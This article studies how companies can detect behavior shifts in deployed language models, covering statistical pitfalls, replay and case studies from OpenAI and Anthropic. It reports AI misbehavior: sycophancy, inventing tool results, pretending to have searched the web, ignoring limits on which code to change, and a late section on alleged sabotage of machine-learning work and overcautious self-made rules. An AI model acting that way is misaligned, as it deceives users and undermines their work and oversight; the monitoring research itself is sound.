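False findings are a serious problem without such a correction. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that question another model and report patterns in its behavior. One task was finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. False discovery rates ranged from about 40 to 95 percent.

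The researchers then had the systems use half their queries to test the proposed patterns, and applied a correction related to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This lowered the false discovery rate to about their 10 percent target, but the systems made 36 percent fewer true discoveries on average. A company that applies a correction to its clusters should also expect to miss some real shifts.

### Comparing a model with itself

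These tests assume that if the model stays the same, two periods differ only because of chance in sampling. In real traffic, school holidays and news events also change many clusters. A placebo comparison uses two samples from the same model to measure how much difference arises without an update. Splitting one week's conversations at random checks the analysis itself. Comparing two weeks from before the update also captures ordinary changes in traffic.

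If only chance were at work, the z values in a placebo comparison of 2,000 clusters would have a standard deviation of 1, and about 100 clusters would have z values beyond ±1.96. If the standard deviation is 1.5, about 380 will. The analyst can correct for this by dividing each z value in the real comparison by 1.5. Larger samples will not remove variation that comes from real changes in traffic, but the analyst can measure it better by running placebo comparisons over more weeks.

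Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) came close to running a placebo comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their system clusters prompts, collects two models' replies and has a language model propose one difference per cluster. It then tests each proposed difference on other prompts, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate.

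One experiment compared Llama 2 with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed. This is good evidence that the system does not report false differences, although the two models were not identical. On another set of prompts, many of them about people and other named subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. The altered model gave vaguer and less accurate answers to these prompts.

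Pope and colleagues also checked that the system could find a known change. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, ran the comparison four times for each, and recovered the persona every time. A company could run a similar check by adding artificial conversations to its sample that contain a known change. If the analysis misses that change, its failure to find a real shift is weak evidence that the model's behavior stayed the same.

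### Accounts as the unit

Conversations from the same account tend to be alike, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. Suppose the 24 conversations before the update came from 24 accounts. Of the 47 after it, 25 came from one person running a script on a single account, and the other 22 each came from a different account. The number of conversations showing the behavior has nearly doubled, with a z of 2.7, but the number of accounts has fallen from 24 to 23.

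In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, about 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people. If each person's sessions were all alike, the study would contain only about 235,000 independent observations. The actual number of independent observations is probably between 235,000 and 400,000, and it will be lower relative to the number of sessions for tasks that a few heavy users dominate.

Counting the accounts with at least one refusal is not enough, because if people chat more after the update, more of them will get a refusal even if the model refuses at the same rate. Sampling one random conversation per account avoids this problem but discards much of the data.

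A cluster bootstrap uses all the data. The analyst draws accounts at random, with replacement, takes all the conversations from each account drawn, and recalculates the change from before to after the update. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the change is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to analyze reviews of 82 scientific papers. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times because reviews of the same paper are not independent.

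### How labeling errors shrink a change

A labeling model's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it labels correctly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

If both error rates stay the same, the last term cancels when the analyst subtracts one period from the other:

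measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

When sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, the measured change is 0.8 times the true change, so the true rise from 5 to 10 percent in the earlier example appeared as a rise from 14 to 18 percent. False alarms also add noise. To detect this rise, the analyst needs about 1,300 conversations per period, instead of the 430 needed without classification errors.

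For rare behaviors, false alarms matter much more than missed cases, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content that breaks a platform's rules. Suppose a behavior doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 percent of conversations, and the labeling model finds 90 percent of real cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations. The measured rate then rises by only 8 percent, from 0.109 to 0.118 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 2.2 million conversations per period, compared with 235,000 if the labels were perfect.

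If the analyst knows the error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate, which is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. This restores the size of the change but doesn't make it easier to detect, because it magnifies the noise by the same factor. The correction also becomes unstable if the labeling model is poor, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

In some cases no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the fault patterns in conversations with a transaction assistant. The judge reported no faults in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true fault rate.

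### When the labeling model changes

The errors cancel only if the same labeling model makes them at the same rate in both periods. Suppose the assistant refuses 5 percent of requests both before and after an update. The old labeling model, with the same 10 percent error rates as before, labels 14 percent of conversations from before the update as refusals. A better model, used after the update and wrong about only 5 percent of refusals and 5 percent of other conversations, labels 9.5 percent as refusals. Refusals seem to have fallen by almost a third, although the assistant has not changed. A larger sample would make this false shift look more certain.

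A very small change in the labeling model's error rate can be larger than a real change in a rare behavior. If the share of ordinary conversations that the labeling model wrongly flags rises from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, the measured rate goes up by 0.02 percentage points, which is twice the size of a real increase from 0.01 to 0.02 percent.

Companies that always label with their newest model, as Anthropic planned to do in Clio, risk changing the labeling model at the same time as the model under study. The safest remedy is to relabel both periods with one model. At 2024 prices, labeling one facet for 235,000 conversations would cost a little over $100 per period.

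Labeling conversations from before and after the update with the same model only works if the company still has the earlier ones. If it has deleted them, it can label the same recent sample with both the old and the new labeling model. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how much of an apparent shift comes from the change of labeling model. Changing the embedding model causes a similar problem, because embeddings from the two models can't be compared directly. The analyst has to embed the old summaries again with the new model before comparing them with new ones or assigning new conversations to old clusters.

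Even an unchanged labeling model may make different errors on a new model's replies, as with the gentler refusals. To check this, people need to hand-label some conversations from each model version. At Anthropic, these would have to be conversations that users had chosen to share.

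## How can a change in the model be told from a change in its users?

A higher refusal rate after an update may come from a change in how people use the model rather than from a stricter model, even if the labels are perfect and the difference is statistically significant.

### Why users change at the same time as the model

A release attracts people who want to try the new model, and they may not ask the same things as regular users. Regular users also change what they ask for. Someone who used to ask for help with one spreadsheet formula may ask a better model to build the whole budget. Other changes only coincide with the release, such as the start of exams or a new file upload button.

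Users also adapt over the weeks after an update. If the new model refuses questions about dog medicine, some owners will learn to say they are vets, and others will stop asking. Refusals will then fall, even though the model is as strict as it was at launch.

Rates of misbehavior can change a great deal without a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations. In the median case, the weekly rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. The differences between models exceeded the variation within them only among the largest changes. Users did not cause all of the variation within models, because OpenAI also adjusted system prompts while each model was in service.

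### A refusal rate that rises without a stricter model

Suppose a company takes 100,000 conversations from before an update and 100,000 from after it:

| Topic | Conversations before | Refusals before | Conversations after | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60,000 | 600 (1%) | 40,000 | 400 (1%) |
| Writing | 30,000 | 600 (2%) | 30,000 | 600 (2%) |
| Health | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 30,000 | 2,700 (9%) |
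| All topics | 100,000 | 2,200 (2.2%) | 100,000 | 3,700 (3.7%) |

The overall refusal rate has risen by two thirds, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise (z ≈ 20). The rate rose because three times as many people asked about health, where both models refuse most. The new model refuses no more often than the old one on any topic, and slightly less often on health.

Reweighting corrects for this. The analyst takes the new model's refusal rate on each topic and averages these rates using the old shares of the topics:

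reweighted rate = sum over topics of (share before × refusal rate after)

If people had kept asking about the same topics, the refusal rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 2.1 percent (0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 9%).

The analyst could instead use the new shares for both models. The old model would then have refused 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.0 percent, compared with the new model's 3.7. The improvement is 0.3 points instead of 0.1, because health counts for more. If a model becomes stricter on one topic and more lenient on another, refusals can seem to rise or fall depending on which shares are used. The analyst should therefore choose the shares before seeing the results, and report the rates for separate topics as well.

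### What reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting assumes that the requests within a topic are alike. Suppose the old model refuses 5 percent of general health questions and 30 percent of questions about doses. If a fifth of health questions are about doses, it refuses 10 percent overall. If that share rises to half, it refuses 17.5 percent. An analyst who has only a "health" category would mistake this usage shift for a stricter model. Joint clustering can supply much finer topics, but each topic then contains fewer conversations, and more topics fall below the aggregation threshold.

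Reweighting also loses information when the mix changes a lot. If a topic shrinks from 10 percent of conversations to 1 percent, each remaining conversation on it has to count ten times. A sample of 100,000 conversations is then about as informative as an unweighted sample of 55,000. Requests that nobody made before the update, such as those that rely on a new ability, have no old rate to compare with, so the analyst can only report them separately.

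The analyst also should not reweight by everything that differs between the two periods. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9 percent of the others. At those rates, if the share of users who push back doubled from 15 to 30 percent, sycophancy would rise from about 10.4 to 11.7 percent even if the model did not change.

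When reweighting conversations to correct for a change in users, it is safer to use only what the user did before the model replied, such as the topic of the first message. Reweighting by pushback could remove part of the model's own effect, because users might push back more when the new model disagrees with them more often. Clio's usual request facet covers the whole conversation, so the analyst would need a facet about the opening message alone.

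### Five designs

Reweighting works only for differences that an analyst has recorded. Some study designs prevent many of these differences from arising, or cancel them out. From weakest to strongest as evidence of a behavior shift, they are:

| Design | What it controls for | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over many months | Nothing by itself | New users, seasons, product changes |
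| Short window around a release | Slow changes | Users who arrive or try new tasks because of the release |
| Comparison with users still on the old model | Events that affect everyone | Differences between people who switch and people who stay |
| Random assignment | Differences between the groups at the start | Users who adapt to the model they receive |
| Replay | Differences in the requests | Later messages written for the old model; unrealistic conditions |

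Replay ranks above random assignment here because only replay keeps the requests the same. Random assignment is better at showing the total effect of an update on real use.

### A trend in disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a long trend to study "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, or let Claude make personal decisions for them. Severe cases of even the most common form occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations in the main sample.

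Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, the researchers used over 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10 percent but rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

The researchers checked whether a change in the mix of subjects explained the rise. The six riskiest subjects had become more common, but the rates had also risen within those subjects, so the mix was not the whole explanation. Comparing rates within subjects follows the same logic as reweighting.

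The rise in disempowerment potential among rated conversations does not show that the new models were responsible, because users also disclosed more personal vulnerability over the year. They may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating its replies. Sharma and colleagues add that a more capable model could change the sample by making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about errors. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the 20 conversations rise from 2 to 2.9 percent of the sample, although their number hasn't changed.

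The rise also took several months, whereas a change in the model alone should appear as a jump on release day. The researchers concluded that the releases could not fully explain the rise and did not attribute it to any model version.

### METR's window around a release

A window of a few weeks leaves less time for slow changes. METR used a sample of Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, around a model release, to study how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more.

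For each task, Claude estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR compared that estimate with the time the work took with different Claude models. The estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported the preliminary finding that newer models gave a significant speedup over older ones. Anthropic gave no figure for the size of the effect, and METR was still completing its write-up at the time.

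A change in how people use the model could produce the same finding. Suppose both models make small tasks twice as fast and large tasks five times as fast. If users give the new model more ambitious work, so that large tasks grow from 20 to 50 percent of the total, the average speedup rises from 2.6 to 3.5. Comparing tasks of similar estimated length would remove much of this effect.

Following the same people before and after the release would also help, but Anthropic did not support studies over time in this program. The sample contained only consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, so the results may not apply to programming teams at companies.

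### Users who keep the old model

Some companies keep the old model available for a while after an update. The analyst can then compare both models in the same week, when exams and news events affect users of both. But people choose which model to use, and those who switch early may be enthusiasts with unusual requests.

The analyst can partly correct for this by comparing how much each group changed:

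| Group | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who switched | 3.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 points |
| People who stayed | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 points |

After the release, the rate differs by 2 points between people who moved to the new model and people who stayed on the old one. The groups already differed by 1 point when both used the old model. Subtracting the change among people who stayed from the change among people who moved removes that earlier difference, along with whatever raised the rate by half a point among people who stayed. The remaining 1 point may come from the new model. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

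This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the new model. The analyst can check whether the groups' rates rose and fell together in earlier weeks. Even if they did, the comparison fails if people switched because they had a harder task in mind, which is a common reason to try a better model.

### Random assignment

A company that releases a model in stages can randomly choose which accounts receive it first. Those accounts will then be similar to the rest on average, even in ways the company has never measured. A release that starts with one country or with paying customers lacks this advantage.

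The company should assign whole accounts to each model instead of single conversations. Otherwise the same person will use both models, and habits learned with one will affect how they use the other. The analyst should also keep people in their assigned group even if they find a way to use the other model, because those who switch are not typical.

Random assignment shows whether the update caused a difference, but the update may have done so by changing what users ask. If people discover that the new model explains lab results well, they will ask it more health questions. Its overall refusal rate may then rise, even if it answers every question as the old model would have. Comparing only the first message each account sends after assignment reduces this problem, because users have not yet had time to adapt.

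The group with the new model may also be too small for rare topics. On a service with ten million conversations a day, 1 percent of traffic for a week is 700,000 conversations. If one in 10,000 is about dog medicine, the group contains about 70 conversations on that topic. That is plenty to notice that the model now refuses every such question, but the analyst needs twice as many to detect a rise in refusals from 5 to 15 percent.

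People can also refuse their assignment. METR (2026) ran into this problem in a separate experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, when a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR believes this made its estimate of the speedup too low, and called the results an unreliable signal. Users of a chat assistant have less at stake, but some who hear about a new model they don't have may go to a competitor.

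### Replaying the same requests

Replay means running stored production prompts through another model version, so that both versions answer the same requests. Williams and colleagues choose user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation through the chosen message. The model under study writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for each kind of misbehavior.

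In the refusal example, the company could give its 100,000 earlier conversations to the new model and count the refusals. If the replay were perfectly realistic, the refusal rate would be 2.1 percent, the same as with reweighting. The company would not need to sort the conversations into topics or assume that all health questions are alike.

OpenAI developed its version to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. This is harder than detecting a behavior shift, because users may also change what they ask. The researchers recorded forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised them afterward to reflect a more realistic replay, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

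| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassing content | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very good. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was too low by a factor of 21. It also predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled.

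OpenAI reports that replay's median error across several GPT-5 releases was a factor of 1.5. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least that much, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult production prompts, predicted it correctly in 7.

The simpler assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was more accurate than those tests and about as accurate overall as replay. Replay came closer to the actual rate in only 11 of the 20 categories. It was more useful where behavior changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

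Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead, as Williams and colleagues did with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. An error of 2.44 is small enough to separate common from rare misbehavior, but too large to detect a modest change.

### Why both models need replaying

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The requests matched production, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay, which turned out to cause the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

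They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its replies to conversations from its own period. The model and the software were the same, so this isolated the effect of the conversations. Without the software problems, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is much smaller than 21, but still larger than the change in most of the 20 behaviors between the two models.

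An unrealistic replay can make a model update look like an improvement. For harassment, GPT-5.2 scored 56.0 in production but 37.6 in replay, so comparing its production score with GPT-5.4's replay score of 36.5 would wrongly suggest that harassing content had fallen by a third. Comparing the two replay scores avoids this error but does not detect the rise to 63.4 in production with GPT-5.4, which may have come from users or from something the replay failed to reproduce.

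OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes replaying the same coding sessions, originally run by OpenAI employees, with both models. The company could not let an unreleased model change files or send requests on live systems, so another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from the time and a record of the original session. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to tell the real session from the simulated one, it was right 52.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

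GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the cases were minor. To see what had changed, OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and the model's action. In some of the groups that grew, GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or made changes when the user had only asked a question. Because both models had received the same requests, a change in usage could not explain these increases. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasts from internal coding sessions.

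Even identical prompts can give an unfair comparison. In a separate replay of ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

### Messages written for the old model

Replay works best for the first message in a conversation, because every later message is partly a response to what the old model said. Suppose the old model answers the dog owner by asking how much the dog weighs, and the owner writes "12 kilograms". An analyst who replays the conversation from that message gives the new model a transcript in which the assistant has already agreed to help. The new model may then give a dose, even though in production it would have refused the first message and the owner would never have mentioned the weight.

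This probably makes the two models look more alike than they are. The analyst can replay only opening messages, but will then miss problems that develop over a long conversation. The analyst can also have a model play the user and respond to the new replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But it may matter more for behaviors such as sycophancy and needless refusals, which were not among their 20 categories.

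In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, so the company created training examples based on the ways users had pushed back. It then tested newer models by having them continue conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Anthropic deliberately used these old replies to make the test harder, because the newer models process them as their own and Claude's tendency to stay consistent works against changing course.

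On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the model changed, but we can infer little from it about how often the model is sycophantic in ordinary use, because the conversations were unusually difficult. Anthropic also does not say how much its new training examples contributed, because many other things changed between the two models.

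Selecting only conversations in which a model failed can create an apparent improvement even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives sycophantic replies to a certain kind of question half the time, and an analyst keeps only the conversations in which it did so. If the same model answers those questions again, its rate of sycophancy will seem to fall from 100 to 50 percent. The analyst therefore has to generate new replies from the old model too, and compare the new model's replies with those instead of with the original failures.

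## Which behavior shifts have been found, and how?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several behavior shifts that reached their users. Users or employees usually noticed the change first, and neither company mentions clustering conversations in these accounts.

| What changed | When it began | Who noticed | When the company acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | April 24, 2025 | Some testers before release, then users and staff | April 27–29, 2025 |
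| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Users | September 4, 2025 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | Users | April 7, 2026 |
| Claude Code lost track of its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Users | April 10, 2026 |
| Claude Code became too brief | April 16, 2026 | Anthropic, while investigating users' reports | April 20, 2026 |
| ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often | November 2025 or earlier | Users and staff | From March 2026 |

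### The launch that Anthropic watched with Clio

Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used Clio around the October 2024 release that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer desktop. Staff used the clusters to refine safety measures and to act against accounts that broke the rules. The paper doesn't give the sample size, name any of the clusters, or report a behavior shift. Because the ability was new, Anthropic also had no earlier conversations to compare with. A company can evidently run such a system around a launch, but this case is not evidence that the system finds behavior shifts.

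The same paper has better evidence in its check on Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. For each cluster, the researchers compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how concerning Claude rated them. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to mistakes. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also flagged too few conversations, only 31 percent, in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes.

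Nobody had to suspect a problem with Dungeons & Dragons conversations in advance, and comparing two scores cluster by cluster is much the same calculation as comparing two model versions. This is therefore good evidence that clustering can find a fault confined to one topic. However, the aggregation thresholds used in an ordinary analysis might have hidden some of these clusters.

### Flattery that users rated highly

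OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI does not say how many conversations were sycophantic, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

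Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its evaluations and A/B test and released the model. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the sycophancy, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The A/B test also used thumbs ratings, so it was probably a poor safeguard against this fault. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that uses the same kind of ratings will show an improvement.

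Clustering conversations by request would probably have added little, because a model can flatter people about almost anything. A facet recording whether the assistant had agreed with the user without good reason would have been more useful. If such replies had risen from 5 to 10 percent, about 430 accurately labeled conversations with each version would usually have been enough to detect the increase, and even a small A/B test on ChatGPT produces far more conversations.

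OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk in GPT-4o without needing clustering to identify it. Its staff had been discussing the risk "for a while", and researchers were studying related problems, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's replies had become worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. In its postmortem of September 2025, Anthropic describes three overlapping bugs:

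| Bug | Models | What happened | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | Worse replies; 0.8% of requests misrouted at first, 16% in the worst hour | August 5 to September 4 |
| Wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
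| Fault in the software that selects the next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | Late August to September 12 |

Anthropic gives the share of affected requests for only the routing bug. It also reports that about 30 percent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. The share of users is so much higher than the share of requests because each person sends many requests. If 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 50 would have a 33 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad replies while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

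Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the misrouting much worse. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change.

Privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to user interactions, "in particular when those interactions are not reported to us as feedback", according to the passage Willison quotes. The engineers therefore depended on users' complaints for examples they could read. Anthropic does not say how long this delayed the investigation. On September 9, Anthropic listed two bugs as resolved in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

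Clustering requests probably would not have found the routing bug sooner, because a misrouted request could be about anything. If 5 percent of replies normally contain a serious error, but 25 percent of replies to misrouted requests do, then misrouting 0.8 percent of requests raises the overall error rate only to 5.16 percent. An analyst would need almost 300,000 replies from each period to detect that difference. In the worst hour, the overall rate would be 8.2 percent, which would take about 940 replies to detect.

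Grouping replies by type of server would have been far more efficient, because on the same assumptions, about 50 replies from each type are enough to tell a rate of 5 percent from one of 25 percent. Clio already records some facts about a conversation, such as the number of turns, without using a language model, so a company could record the server in the same way.

The stray Thai and Chinese characters are even simpler to detect, because a short program can count them. Clio's English summaries of requests would probably have hidden them. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

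### Three changes to Claude Code

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, the program around the model, so Anthropic could immediately rule out the software that had failed the year before. One fault was a deliberate trade-off in which Anthropic reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen and the company's tests showed only slightly worse results. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed it after a month.

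The second was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took over a week to discover and confirm the cause.

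Anthropic found the fault in the brevity instruction by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It ran a wider set of tests than it had before the release, and the instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3 percent.

Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions these changes affected. Each affected a different group at a different time, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

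Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to read files, edit them or run commands. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match closely. Programs log tool calls in a fixed format, so an analyst can count them without using a language model to interpret them. Anthropic could count them in the same way across many more users.

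Clustering might also have helped here, if Anthropic had clustered the problems rather than the requests. Sessions in which Claude forgot its own decisions would probably have formed one group, and sessions in which it gave terse answers another. An analyst could then have seen that the first group started to grow in late March and the second in mid-April. That would have separated two faults that looked like one in the complaints, and the dates would have narrowed down which changes to examine. To find that the forgetfulness began after an hour's pause, the analyst would also have had to compare sessions with and without such a pause.

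### Counting goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked staff to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, though the company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

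When mentions of goblins increased further with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have been spread more evenly.

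This led staff to the cause. A training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had tended to favor answers that mentioned these creatures, and the habit had spread to other styles. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

Request clusters would be nearly useless here, because only the answers changed. A single mention is also harmless, so few people would report it.

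Counting words works much better. A program can compare the frequency of every word before and after an update, so nobody has to think of "goblin" in advance. OpenAI does not say how common "goblin" was, but suppose it appeared in one reply in 10,000 before the update and then rose by 175 percent. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 different words, about 400,000 replies from each period would usually be enough to detect the rise.

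Many other words would also become more frequent because of news events or new uses of the product. Request clusters also help distinguish these causes from a change in the model. If a word becomes more common only in conversations about one subject, users have probably started to ask about something new. The model's style has probably changed if the word becomes more common across unrelated subjects, such as spreadsheets, cover letters and dog medicine.

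### Complaints about Claude Fable 5.2

The events of November 2026 are less clear. On November 24, Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Others soon made similar claims. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes one case in which the founder of a dating service accused Claude of silently adding rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences.

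Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Arbus, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made for itself during a long task. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), he added that this was not specific to machine learning and also happened with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. He asked people with complaints to send their session IDs.

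Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5.2 that it had restricted the model's progress during training in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development (quoted in Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). In areas such as improving the design of language models, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's conduct in June had also made users suspicious. When it released Fable 5, it applied safeguards that made the model less effective at some AI research without telling users at the time, although the system card published with the model disclosed this. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden safeguards with visible ones within two days.

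The evidence for sabotage in November is weak. One developer compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Gemini had trained for 4,000. Gemini then audited the developer's other projects and reported deliberate choices to slow them down. Other users got Claude to admit to mistakes, but Breunig argues that a model's apology is not evidence. Pressing a model to explain its sabotage may well produce a confession, just as a facet defined as "what went wrong" will produce a fault for every conversation.

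Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reports in *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) that after Xinya Du corrected one experiment, the gap shrank to 7 percent and was no longer statistically significant. That weakens the accusation, although a small experiment can miss a real difference. KIberblick knew of no independent investigation as of November 28, and says the limits on Fable 5.2 might still affect work that users consider ordinary machine learning.

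This is a question that aggregate monitoring could do much to settle, because the explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What an analyst should find |
|---|---|
| Overcaution | Ignored instructions in long tasks on all subjects, with both models |
| Limits set in training | Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 in the restricted areas, but better elsewhere |
| Sabotage of machine-learning work | More harmful, unreported changes in machine-learning tasks than in other tasks of similar length and difficulty |

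An analyst could cluster long coding sessions by task and label each session by whether Claude departed from the user's instructions without mentioning it. The analyst would need to check the labels carefully, since a subtle bug may be an honest mistake. Replaying the same tasks with the old and new models would also help. But only Anthropic has the conversations to do this at scale, and users who already distrust the company may not accept its answer.

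### What users notice and what counting adds

Users can notice kinds of change that nobody at the company has thought to measure. Someone who works with a model every day informally compares hundreds of replies and can often describe what is different. Unlike a cluster, feedback that users submit also gives staff a conversation they are allowed to read.

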